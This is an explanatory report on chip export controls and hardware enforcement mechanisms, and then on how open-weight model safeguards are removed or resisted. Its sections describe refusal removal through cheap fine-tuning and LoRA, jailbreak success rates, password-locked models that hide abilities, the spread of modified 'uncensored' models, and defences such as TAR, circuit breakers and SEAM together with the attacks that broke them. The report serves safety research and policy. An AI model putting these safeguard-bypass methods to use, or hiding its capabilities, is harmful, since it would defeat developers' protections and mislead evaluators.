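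A company can also rent chips in another country, which gives it the full speed of an unrestricted chip without handling the hardware. In its 2023 rule, the Bureau cited reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres outside China. It therefore required a licence for exports to companies headquartered in China, including their operations in other countries. The rule did not stop Chinese companies from renting time on chips that someone else owned.

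Smuggling and renting probably explain some of the lack of interest in unlocking. Because of them, a better lock on the H20 would have made little difference to the total computing power available to Chinese developers.

### The rules of 2026

In January 2026 the US government, which had allowed sales of restricted chips to China, began considering sales of some unrestricted ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The Bureau names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. AMD's published figures for the MI325X give a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory speed of 6,000 gigabytes per second, so the Bureau seems to have set its limits just above that chip.

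The limit of 21,000 is nearly nine times the TPP of the H20. A chip below it still needs a licence, however, and the exporter has to meet several conditions:

- Shipments of the chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States.
- The exports must not delay orders from US customers or take up factory capacity that would have served them.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users who are based in China or certain other countries or have a parent company there.
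- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test the chips there before they leave.

The US government also takes a 25 percent fee on the sales, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' analyses.

The laboratory test is clearly better than relying on the maker's published specifications. The lab picks a sample from each batch and checks the TPP, memory speed, link speed and memory capacity against the application. The exporter must also explain any change in the chip's specifications since launch. But the test measures how the chip performs with the firmware it came with. It would reveal that a maker had understated the chip's speed, but it would reveal locked speed only if the testers tried to unlock it, as reviewers did with Intel's AVX-512.

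The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, covers rented computing. It requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will supply a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A data centre that starts to serve such customers later also needs a licence, and one that already served them has 90 days to get one. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

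The same rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Bureau considers likely routes for smuggling. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they report what they do. These requirements don't change the chips, so enforcement depends on exporters and data centres knowing who their customers are, and on officials finding out when they don't.

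### What a chip could enforce by itself

Several proposals would have the chip enforce some of these rules. In 2023 the Bureau asked for designs that would keep a powerful chip from being useful for training the largest models, and it offered to consider exempting such chips from the licence requirement. Four mechanisms come up most often.

Signed firmware is already common, and it keeps a speed limit in place unless the buyer can defeat the signature check or obtain the maker's private signing key. In 2022 a group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network, demanded that the company remove its mining limiter, and leaked certificates that Nvidia had used to sign software. Those certificates were for Windows drivers, not firmware, but a firmware signing key could also be stolen.

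A usage licence would go further by requiring the chip to have a signed permit from the maker or a regulator, good for a set time or amount of work. The chip would slow down or stop when the permit ran out. Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND call this "offline licensing" in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), a response to the Bureau's request. A smuggled chip would eventually become useless because nobody would renew its permit, but every lawful owner would also depend on whoever issues the permits.

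A cap on linked chips would let buyers run fast chips only in small groups. The Bureau's example was a set of up to 256 AI chips that can exchange data freely among themselves but can't send or receive more than 1 gigabyte per second outside the set. Each chip would prove its identity to the others with a cryptographic signature, using a key stored in a tamperproof part of its silicon.

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, or just under two months on its 2,048 chips. Under such a cap, a set of 256 would need about 15 months for the same work. That is a serious delay, but it would shrink as chips and training methods improved. The cap also has the same weakness as the 2022 limit on links, because it assumes that training needs a lot of traffic between chips. Google DeepMind researchers reported in *DiLoCo* (2023) that they could train small language models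 with 500 times less communication than usual.

Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a private key that no other chip has. The time this takes sets an upper limit on the distance:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server, the farthest light could travel and return in that time. In practice it is closer, because signals travel through cables at about two thirds of the speed of light. Shanghai is roughly 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Shanghai could not answer a server in Singapore in less than 25 milliseconds. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer. The method works only if the key stays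 inside the chip, because someone who copied the key could have another machine in Singapore answer for a chip in Shanghai.

### Stopping tampering or showing that it happened

Some protections are meant to stop an owner from changing a chip, while others only make it possible to detect that the owner has changed or moved it. The two need quite different levels of security.

Signed firmware, usage licences and caps on linked chips fail if anyone finds a way past them, and a chip's owner can spend years trying in private. *TEE.fail* (2025), by researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, showed that someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract keys that Intel and AMD server processors use to prove they are genuine. Those were not graphics chips, and a maker who designed for this threat could do better. But the Bureau's example depends on a "tamperproof"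 store for this kind of key.

Seals, audits and location checks can work even if the owner can defeat the chip's protections, as long as someone notices. A smuggler can disconnect a chip from the internet so that it never responds to a location check, but officials can use the missing response to identify which chip to ask about. The chip still runs at full speed, though, and an official who learns that it is missing may have no way to get it back from China. Seals are even less useful, because someone has to be able to inspect them.

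Evidence of tampering with a restricted chip such as the H20 would be useful only if officials could inspect Chinese data centres, so any limit on the chip's speed has to be one that the owner can't remove. Smuggling is easier to address, because exporters want to keep their licences and officials could use a record of missing chips to identify which distributors to stop supplying.

### The case for a mandate and the objections to it

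Supporters of mandatory location checks argue that the checks would both stop smuggling and allow more exports. They say officials could let companies sell sensitive chips to Malaysia or Indonesia without worrying that the buyers would pass them on. Some chip companies agree, and have written to Congress to dispute the claim that tracking would hurt US sales abroad. The argument has become stronger since November, because exporters now need a licence to sell to either country and so have more to gain from being able to show where their chips are.

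In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that "of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from an interview in MIT Technology Review. Foster has an interest in the matter, he said that Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company didn't respond to requests for comment. His account is still plausible, because the H100 already contains a unique private key that it can use to prove its identity, and that is the hardest part of a location check to add later.

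Nvidia publicly objects to built-in remote controls on security grounds. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025) that such a control would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He compared it with the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave the US government a way to read messages and in which researchers soon found weaknesses. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has also argued that mandatory mechanisms would create new security risks.

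Whoever stole the issuing key for usage licences, or took over the server that sends out permits, could threaten to shut down data centres around the world. This is a strong argument against usage licences, but a much weaker one against a location check that only signs a reply and cannot turn the chip off. Such a check does reveal something about the customer, but many data centres publish their addresses anyway.

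Nvidia also worries that it would lose customers if the United States made tracking and shutdown features compulsory. Chinese buyers would have a further reason to prefer Chinese chips, and buyers in other countries might begin to prefer them too. Such features already concern China, whose internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain alleged ones in the H20. Nvidia denied that there were any.

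### The Chip Security Act

The main proposal before Congress is the Chip Security Act. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with Foster as co-lead, and Senator Tom Cotton leads the Senate version. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the bill is meant to detect and prevent the smuggling of advanced chips.

The bill is less demanding than the debate about kill switches might suggest. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several mechanisms that would count:

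- regular audits or inventories at the place where the chips are supposed to be
- regular certifications by a US company that it still controls all of its chips
- location checks through a trusted landmark server, using software or firmware
- other mechanisms that the Secretary of Commerce approves

The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 keeps this approach. It gives the Secretary up to a year after the bill becomes law to require a mechanism on exported chips, but only "to the maximum extent practicable". An amendment Huizenga (2026) offered in June would first have the government assess which mechanisms would work.

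Some critics think the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that Commerce could choose audits and never require location checks. The audits need only be "periodic", so a data centre that knew when the inspectors were coming could bring chips back for the day or hide evidence. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, wants inspections to be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are. She also considers the deadlines far too long. Both complaints follow fairly directly from the wording she quotes, though Commerce could fix the audit problem by setting stricter rules.

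Congress has not yet passed the Chip Security Act, but it may soon do so as part of the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for decades. In July 2026 the Office of Senator Banks, in *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), named the act as one of three chip bills that senators expected to add. The others were the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's newer Blackwell line for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to attach three chip-export bills. The Chip Security Act is presumably one of them.

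If it becomes law in its March form, the Act will require a way to verify whether someone has diverted a chip to a forbidden destination. That would help against smuggling, but it would not stop the lawful owner of an H20 in China from trying to restore the arithmetic capability that Nvidia removed.

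## How are released models restricted, and how easily do refusals and suppressed abilities return?

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October 2026. It reduced the model's hacking ability before releasing the weights, much as Nvidia reduced the H20's arithmetic speed before selling the chip in China. Like most major open-weight models, K3.1 Pro also has refusal training. The two limits work differently, and there is far more evidence about how easily buyers can remove refusals than about how easily they can restore suppressed abilities.

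### What Moonshot held back

Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by applying much more post-training to Kimi K3, an earlier open-weight model. According to Maier, the company traced the model's growing hacking ability to security material in the general data for mid-training (a stage between pretraining and post-training) and to a set of security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

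This is a form of data filtering, since Moonshot left material out of the training data instead of training the model to fail. But Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on K3, so the filtering probably didn't remove whatever hacking skill K3 already had.

To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the model with a version trained on the full data. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the target run code of the attacker's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives the scores of K3 and of an open-weight model from DeepSeek.

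| Model | Tasks solved | Equivalent out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro trained on the full data | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

All four percentages are consistent with a test of 21 tasks, or a multiple of 21. If there were 21, the model trained on filtered data completed two fewer tasks than the one trained on the full data, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Even if the gap is real, the filtering did not reduce the ability by much. Moonshot's additional training raised the score by 57 points over K3 with the full data and by 48 with the filtered data. Most of the gain evidently came from general coding skill, which Moonshot did not want to remove.

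Moonshot's stated aim, as Baptista quotes it, was to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", not to make the model bad at hacking. The company says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Filtering also put it just below V4.1-Flash, which the unfiltered version would have beaten.

Moonshot also argues that open weights help defenders, such as teams that maintain old software and rarely get a security review. This is a reasonable argument for releasing a capable model, but it applies equally to the unfiltered version. The company may also have had its own government in mind, since China had proposed a week earlier to ban exports of AI technology that generates malware.

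TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that anyone could download the weights from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. No published work tests whether further training restores the missing skill. Outsiders would find it hard to measure a full recovery, because Moonshot did not release the unfiltered version and the test for that skill is Moonshot's own. They also have little reason to try, since the released model already solves four tasks in five.

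The closest outside evidence is NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the British and American governments' AI testing institutes published jointly in July. On 41 tasks involving flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, K3 never managed to run code of its choosing, while the strongest models in the comparison succeeded on an average of 20. But K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to attack systems during the tests, according to TechInformed's *Open Weight AI Model Kimi K3 Completes Simulated Network Attack*.

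Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) of the research organisation FAR.AI report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that Kimi K3.1 Pro refuses almost all direct harmful requests, but that they could bypass its safeguards on up to 99.4 percent of these requests.

### Why a refusal leaves the knowledge in place

The idea that fine-tuning adds only a thin "wrapper" to a model comes from Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They studied whether fine-tuning deletes an ability that a model gained in pretraining or only changes how the model uses it. They worked mainly with small models that they had built or trained to have particular abilities, so they knew what each one could do.

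If f is the original ability and x is the input, the change looks like this:

before fine-tuning: output = f(x)

after fine-tuning: output = g(f(x))

Here g is the wrapper, a small extra operation on the result of the old ability. In one experiment, the old ability was counting how often one letter appears in a string, and the researchers fine-tuned the model to count another. Suppose the old letter is a, the new one is b, and every fine-tuning example has two more b's than a's. The model can get them all right by counting the a's and adding two. A model that does this has not learned to count b's, and it will answer five for a string with three a's and nine b's.

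Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically produced such shortcuts when the model already had a relevant ability. The old ability was still there. They could often read the original answer from the model's internal layers, even when its output no longer contained it. They could also make the model use the old ability again by disabling a few weights or nodes, or by fine-tuning it for a few more steps.

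Refusal training fits the same pattern. Here f is the model's ability to answer a question, and g replaces the answer with a refusal when the request looks harmful. Once the model refuses, the training error is already low, and nothing rewards the model for also losing the knowledge. The weights also change little, because the learning rate (η in the update formula) is often ten to a thousand times lower in fine-tuning than in pretraining.

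This evidence is limited because a model that counts letters is very different from a chatbot. The researchers repeated part of the work on language models trained on simple children's stories and got similar results, but those models were also small. Attempts to remove refusals from large commercial models give better evidence of how superficial those refusals are.

### Ten examples, and less than $200

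In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on only ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Afterwards, the model complied with nearly any harmful instruction. The researchers did not have the model's weights and used the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold to customers.

The second group worked on downloaded weights. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) describes using LoRA, a common, inexpensive form of fine-tuning, to remove the refusals from Meta's largest open-weight chat model of the time, which has 70 billion weights. The work took one rented GPU and less than $200, and one engineer did most of it.

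The researchers tested the result with 783 harmful requests, which they wrote partly with another model's help. Meta's version refused 618 of them, or 78.9 percent, and the modified version refused three. The modification did not measurably damage the model's other abilities. Its score on a broad test of knowledge went from 0.62 to 0.63, and its score on a test of common sense went from 0.82 to 0.83.

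These figures measure only how willing the models are to answer. The researchers counted refusals by searching the answers for typical phrases, which misses some refusals and doesn't check whether an answer is correct. A model that no longer refuses to explain a cyberattack may still explain it badly. This was somewhat reassuring in 2023, because open-weight models weren't very good at such tasks, but it is much less so with K3.1 Pro.

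Developers have since tried to make refusals harder to remove, and researchers can now compare these attempts using standard tests such as TamperBench. In its second key update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) still described techniques for reducing the risks of open-weight models as immature.

### Hiding an ability on purpose

A model that gives bad answers may still be able to give good ones, so suppressing a capability is not necessarily safer than training a model to refuse. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues tested this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained language models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, the models imitated the answers of a much weaker model, so anyone testing them would have concluded that they lacked the ability.

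The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password. Fine-tuning the locked models on a few examples of the task done well was often enough to restore full performance. To their surprise, fine-tuning on one locked ability could also unlock others, even those behind different passwords.

They also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where someone can grade an answer but has no good example to show the model. This often worked too, but less dependably. Reinforcement learning strengthens successes when they occur, so it does little if the locked model almost never succeeds.

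Undoing suppression therefore takes slightly more than undoing a refusal, because it also requires good examples or some way to tell good work from bad. Judging the work is easy in programming, where software can check the result, and harder in a field where few people could do the task themselves. Greenblatt and colleagues warned that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people supplying the examples. But unlocking one ability can unlock others, so a developer can't count on a shortage of expert examples in the sensitive field to keep a model's ability there suppressed.

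The main objection to applying these results to real products is that the researchers deliberately preserved the ability, by training each model to keep doing the task well whenever the prompt contained the password. A developer who wants to suppress an ability for everyone has no reason to do that, and the ability might fade without that training. The experiments show that a model that looks incapable can regain full performance after training on a few examples, but not that every suppressed ability would return so easily.

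They are also weak evidence about the hacking skill that K3.1 Pro lost. Moonshot did not train the model to fail at anything, so there may be no hidden skill for a few examples to bring back, and a buyer might have to teach the model the missing material.

### Losing refusals by accident

People can also weaken a model's refusals unintentionally. Qi, Zeng and colleagues also fine-tuned models on ordinary collections of instructions and helpful replies, which developers use to make models more useful. After training on one of these collections, the smallest Llama 2 chat model gave harmful answers to about 16 percent of their test requests, up from 0.3 percent. Deliberate attacks had a much larger effect, but people fine-tuning on ordinary data would have had no reason to expect any change.

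The wrapper account could explain this. If refusal depends on a small change to the model, training on something unrelated can gradually undo it. In ordinary fine-tuning data, the right response to almost every request is to help, so each step moves the weights a little towards answering, and no examples of refusal move them back.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), consider the loss of safeguards through fine-tuning a critical failure, because ordinary users now fine-tune models routinely. They think most well-meaning developers don't know that they are offering a model with weaker safeguards. They also found that seemingly trivial changes in the fine-tuning could considerably alter the results of a safety test, so passing one test after fine-tuning is weak evidence that a model is still safe.

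*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimates that 21 percent of Hugging Face downloads are of models fine-tuned from other models. Some of these are presumably the original developers' own versions, with their safety training intact. The rest may have weaker refusals than the original developers' tests suggest.

### How modified models spread

The number of deliberately modified models is easier to estimate, because the people who publish them usually advertise the modification. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, Garcia, May and colleagues (2026) searched Hugging Face for models whose makers had deliberately removed refusals. They found 3,471 published between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 repackaged copies, most of them compressed to run on ordinary computers.

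Modified models have been appearing faster since late 2025, when someone released a tool that automated most of the work. People published about 89 new models a month before the release and about 338 a month in the months after it. By March, at least 1,055 accounts had published a modified model, and 61 percent of them had published only one.

An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), reported a higher count of 11,598 such models among more than 700,000 on the same site. The two counts may not conflict, because Garcia and colleagues found 11,635 models when copies are included. Both counts are rough. Garcia and colleagues used a language model to sort their search results without checking its accuracy, and they did not cover other sites or private copies.

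Some of these models still refuse some requests. Sokhansanj (2025), cited by Garcia and colleagues, tested models of this kind and found that they complied with 74.1 percent of unsafe requests. Some amateurs evidently remove refusals less thoroughly than the researchers who modified Llama 2.

The models counted in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* had about 179 million downloads in total, an average of 15,461 each. A few very popular models raise the average, and one person or program may download the same file many times. Still, the cost of removing refusals matters little to most users, because they can download a model that someone else has modified, without knowing how the modification works. If someone spends $200 on a modification and 15,461 people download the result, the cost is just over one cent per person.

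Copying also makes modified models hard to withdraw. Each original has 2.4 repackaged copies on average, usually under other people's accounts, so deleting the original hardly affects the supply. Repackaging is more concentrated than production, and three accounts are responsible for 52 percent of the copies. Hugging Face could therefore slow the spread more by acting against a few repackagers than by pursuing a thousand producers, though this wouldn't remove copies that people already have. One of the three accounts disappeared from the site after the count, along with its 936 copies, but Garcia and colleagues report that its models are still available as copies elsewhere.

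The same researchers found 1,643 programs on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that use or recommend a modified model. They classed a quarter of these programs as explicitly malicious, meaning they were for purposes such as fraud, hacking or writing malware. The rest could have legitimate uses. A security tester, for example, may need a model that will discuss attacks. The harm is better established for images. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

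The size of K3.1 Pro offers some protection against this kind of spread. Many modified models have between 3 and 8 billion weights and run on a laptop or a single gaming card. K3.1 Pro has about 2.8 trillion weights. Even heavily compressed, to half a byte per weight, it takes up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of nearly 60 RTX 4090s. Few individuals could run it, let alone fine-tune it. But a company with enough hardware could run a modified copy and sell access over the internet to people who lack the hardware or skill to do this themselves. At least one company already sells access to smaller modified models.

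## Can training make a model's safeguards hard to remove?

Ordinary safety training does not prepare a model for further training by a buyer. The developer adjusts the weights until the model refuses harmful requests and then stops, even if a few steps of fine-tuning would undo the change. In 2023, Henderson and colleagues proposed searching for weights that hinder harmful fine-tuning but still allow useful fine-tuning. Several groups have since tried this on large language models, usually by simulating the buyer's fine-tuning during safety training.

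### How TAR rehearses an attack

The best-known method is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025). The paper assumes an attacker who has all the weights and can fine-tune them for about 500 steps. It excludes attackers who can afford a large part of the original training cost, since they could train their own unrestricted model.

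TAR begins with an ordinary safeguard. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, so that hazardous biology text produced something like random noise in its internal layers. This safeguard alone cut the model's score on a test of hazardous biology from 70.5 to 27.3 percent, close to random guessing, but fine-tuning attacks brought the score back to 61.6 percent on average.

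The second stage is meant to make the safeguard last. It repeats the following cycle 750 times:

1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would. This is the inner loop.
2. Check at several points along the way how well the safeguard is holding up in the copy.
3. Work out how to change the starting weights so that the safeguard would have held up better, and how to change them so that the model keeps its ordinary abilities.
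4. Throw the copy away and apply both changes to the starting weights. This is the outer loop.

In symbols, the outer loop looks for the starting weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

λ₁ × average of S(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × R(θ)

attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and the average runs over several kinds of attack. S is large when the safeguard has failed, and R is large when the model has lost ordinary ability. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each matters. TAR trains the model to be useful before an attack and still safe after one.

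R combines the model's error on ordinary text with a measure of how far the model's internal activity on that text has drifted since the start of the second stage.

The choice of S was important. Henderson and colleagues had tried to make the attacker's error as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues did the same, the error rose sharply in the attacker's first few steps and then fell again, so an attacker could overcome the safeguard by continuing. They got better results by keeping the model's predictions uncertain throughout the attack. Llama 3 chooses each piece of text from 128,256 possibilities, and its predictions are most uncertain when it gives them all equal probability, which makes its output on the hazardous subject useless.

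Calculating exactly how each starting weight affects the result of a 64-step attack would take a lot of computation. As an approximation, TAR calculates which way the attacked weights should move to restore the safeguard, and moves the starting weights in the same direction.

### What TAR achieved and what it cost

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are a proxy for dangerous knowledge and don't ask for it directly. Each has four options, so random guessing scores about 25 percent. The attacks ran for 500 steps, far longer than the 64-step attacks simulated during training.

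| Subject | Hazardous knowledge, no defence | With TAR, before attack | With TAR, average after attack | Ordinary knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% and 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% and 56.5% |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% and 60.7% |

The same attacks raised the biology scores of models with earlier safeguards to between 61 and 66 percent, so TAR was a clear improvement. But results varied widely around the average. Of the 26 attacks on the biology safeguard, 18 left the score at 30 percent or less and four brought it back to 60 percent or more. Two of those four used LoRA, the inexpensive kind of fine-tuning that had removed the refusals from Llama 2 for less than $200. They reached 68 and 62 percent, and the first almost completely undid the safeguard.

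TAR also lowered the score for ordinary knowledge by 10.6 percentage points on average. A developer can avoid some of this loss by accepting weaker protection. With a smaller λ₁, the biology model scored 62.5 percent on ordinary knowledge instead of 54.7, but its score on hazardous questions after an attack rose from 35.2 to 39.9 percent.

Buyers could still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes. Training on economics texts raised its economics score by 5 points and barely changed its score on hazardous biology. But a buyer whose data happened to include text on the hazardous subject could end up with a model that performs badly at everything.

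TAR was much less successful at protecting refusals. After tampering, requests designed to get past the safeguards succeeded 63.9 percent of the time with the TAR model, compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary model. Before tampering, the TAR model was the less safe of the two, with these requests succeeding 31.4 percent of the time compared with 14.7 percent. Its score for conversation also fell, from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

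### Circuit breaking

A different approach is to disrupt the model's internal processing when it starts to answer a harmful request. Each layer of a language model turns the text into a long list of numbers, called a representation, which the next layer works on. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes training that changes these lists for harmful requests but not for harmless ones.

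One can think of each list as an arrow. The training turns the arrow for a harmful request until it is at right angles to the original, so the new list has as little as possible in common with the one that would have led to a harmful answer. The later layers then receive no sensible input. The researchers also considered a monitor that would stop the model when the harmful representation appeared, but a buyer could leave it out.

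Circuit breaking works well on a model that nobody has altered. In tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, requests designed to get past the safeguards succeeded 1.4 percent of the time, and the model was almost as good at conversation as before. After fine-tuning, such requests succeeded 84.8 percent of the time, compared with 72.5 percent for a model with ordinary refusal training. The method is therefore better suited to a model on the developer's server than to one that people can download. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reports a 100 percent success rate with a stronger version of one of the original tests, so even without fine-tuning the method may be weaker than the original results suggested.

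### Models that break when someone tampers with them

Some researchers accept that a determined buyer will fine-tune the model, so they try to make the result useless. Wang, Zhu and Wang's *Self-Destructive Language Models* (2025) presents one such method, SEAM, which links harmful and harmless tasks so that progress on the harmful ones damages the model's general ability.

The idea follows from how a training step works. Let g₁ be the gradient for harmful examples, meaning the list of how sensitive the error on them is to each weight, and let g₂ be the same for harmless examples. If an attacker takes one small step of size η to reduce the error on harmful examples, the error on harmless ones changes by roughly this amount:

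change in harmless error ≈ −η × (g₁ · g₂)

When the two gradients point in similar directions, their product g₁ · g₂ is positive, and a harmful step usually does little damage to the rest of the model. SEAM trains the model until the gradients point in opposite directions and the product is negative. Each step towards harmful answers then makes the model worse at everything else. SEAM also trains the model to refuse, and pushes it further from harmful answers so that an attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model.

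The researchers tested this on Llama 2 7B and several other small models. SEAM lowered Llama 2's average score on four general tests from 51.6 to 50.8 percent, and buyers could still fine-tune it for ordinary tasks. In one experiment, the attacker used categories of harmful material that SEAM's training had not covered. The strongest attack raised the undefended model's harmfulness score to 77.5 percent and left its general ability nearly intact. The same attack on the SEAM model produced a harmfulness score of zero and cut general ability to 26.6 percent, because the model no longer gave meaningful answers.

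Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness is above 10 percent and its general ability is above 30 percent. No attack in their main comparison met both conditions. The mildest attack with unfamiliar material did so narrowly, with 11.7 percent harmfulness and 49.7 percent general ability, which suggests that a moderate attack may threaten SEAM more than a strong one. The researchers tried several attacks aimed at the defence itself but left others to future work, particularly attacks that pursue a harmful task while protecting general ability. They also haven't tested SEAM on very large models.

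Self-destruction is a weaker deterrent for a model than it would be for a chip, because someone who ruins a copy of a model still has the original file. They lose only the time and computing spent on that attempt, whereas they would have to buy another chip if they ruined one.

### Repeating the tests

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) was the strongest early challenge to these methods. Qi, Wei and colleagues tested TAR and an earlier defence, RepNoise, which trains a model to turn its internal representations of harmful material into noise. They used the weights that the defences' inventors had published, and mostly kept to the kinds of attack that the inventors said their defences could withstand.

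RepNoise's inventors reported that their model still refused over 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 harmful examples. Their software always presented those examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran the attack five times at each of three training speeds. At two of those speeds, the worst run left the model almost as harmful as one with no defence.

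The same thing happened with TAR. Its inventors had reported that two of three particular attacks failed completely and that the other raised the biology score to about 45 percent. When Qi and colleagues repeated each attack five times, each raised the score above 60 percent at least once. The inventors' figures were within the range of the new results, so they had reported their tests accurately, but they had run too few to see how much the outcome depended on chance. An attacker can run the same attack several times and keep the best result.

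Attacks also succeeded more consistently with a widely used training program than with the inventors' own software, and small changes in settings could make an unreliable attack reliable. TAR's protection seemed to depend on the attacker's training going wrong in its first few steps, and it largely disappeared when the training ran smoothly.

The safeguard in the first published TAR model could be bypassed without tampering, just by changing the format of the questions. The model scored about 25 percent on biology questions in the standard test format, but more than 45 percent in Llama 3's usual conversation format. A later version fixed this but was oversensitive to harmless biology questions. Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on unrelated material restored much of the knowledge that both defences had supposedly removed, which suggests that it had been there all along.

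They also objected to how the results were reported. The first version of the TAR paper gave an average over 28 attacks, 20 of which used the same method on the same biology data with different settings. Only two used LoRA, and both worked. Such an average helps somewhat in judging how a typical attempt would go, but an attacker needs only one method that succeeds.

Tamirisa and colleagues investigated and found two mistakes. They had accidentally included hazardous material in the ordinary text used for training, which explained the problem with the question format. A bug in standard software had also made their test attacks present the data in orders already used in TAR's rehearsals. After correcting both mistakes, they found the protection was consistent for 500 steps and varied after that. They had claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps in the first version of their paper, but claim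 hundreds in the final one.

The revised claim is more defensible because Qi and colleagues attacked TAR for 1,000 steps, so their results don't directly contradict it. But the two successful LoRA attacks in the final paper ran for 500 steps, so even the narrower claim doesn't hold for every common kind of fine-tuning.

### A standard test for 21 models

Qi and colleagues examined only two defences. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) set out to compare many more under the same conditions. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with different defences. They tried nine kinds of tampering on each model, two of which were harmless fine-tuning of the sort an ordinary buyer might do.

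Their software tried 40 combinations of settings for each pair of model and attack, or roughly 7,500 trials in all. A second model scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were. The researchers kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10 percent of its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, the search could have selected models that complied with every request but were too damaged to be useful. One model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59 to 18 percent when the software searched only for harmfulness.

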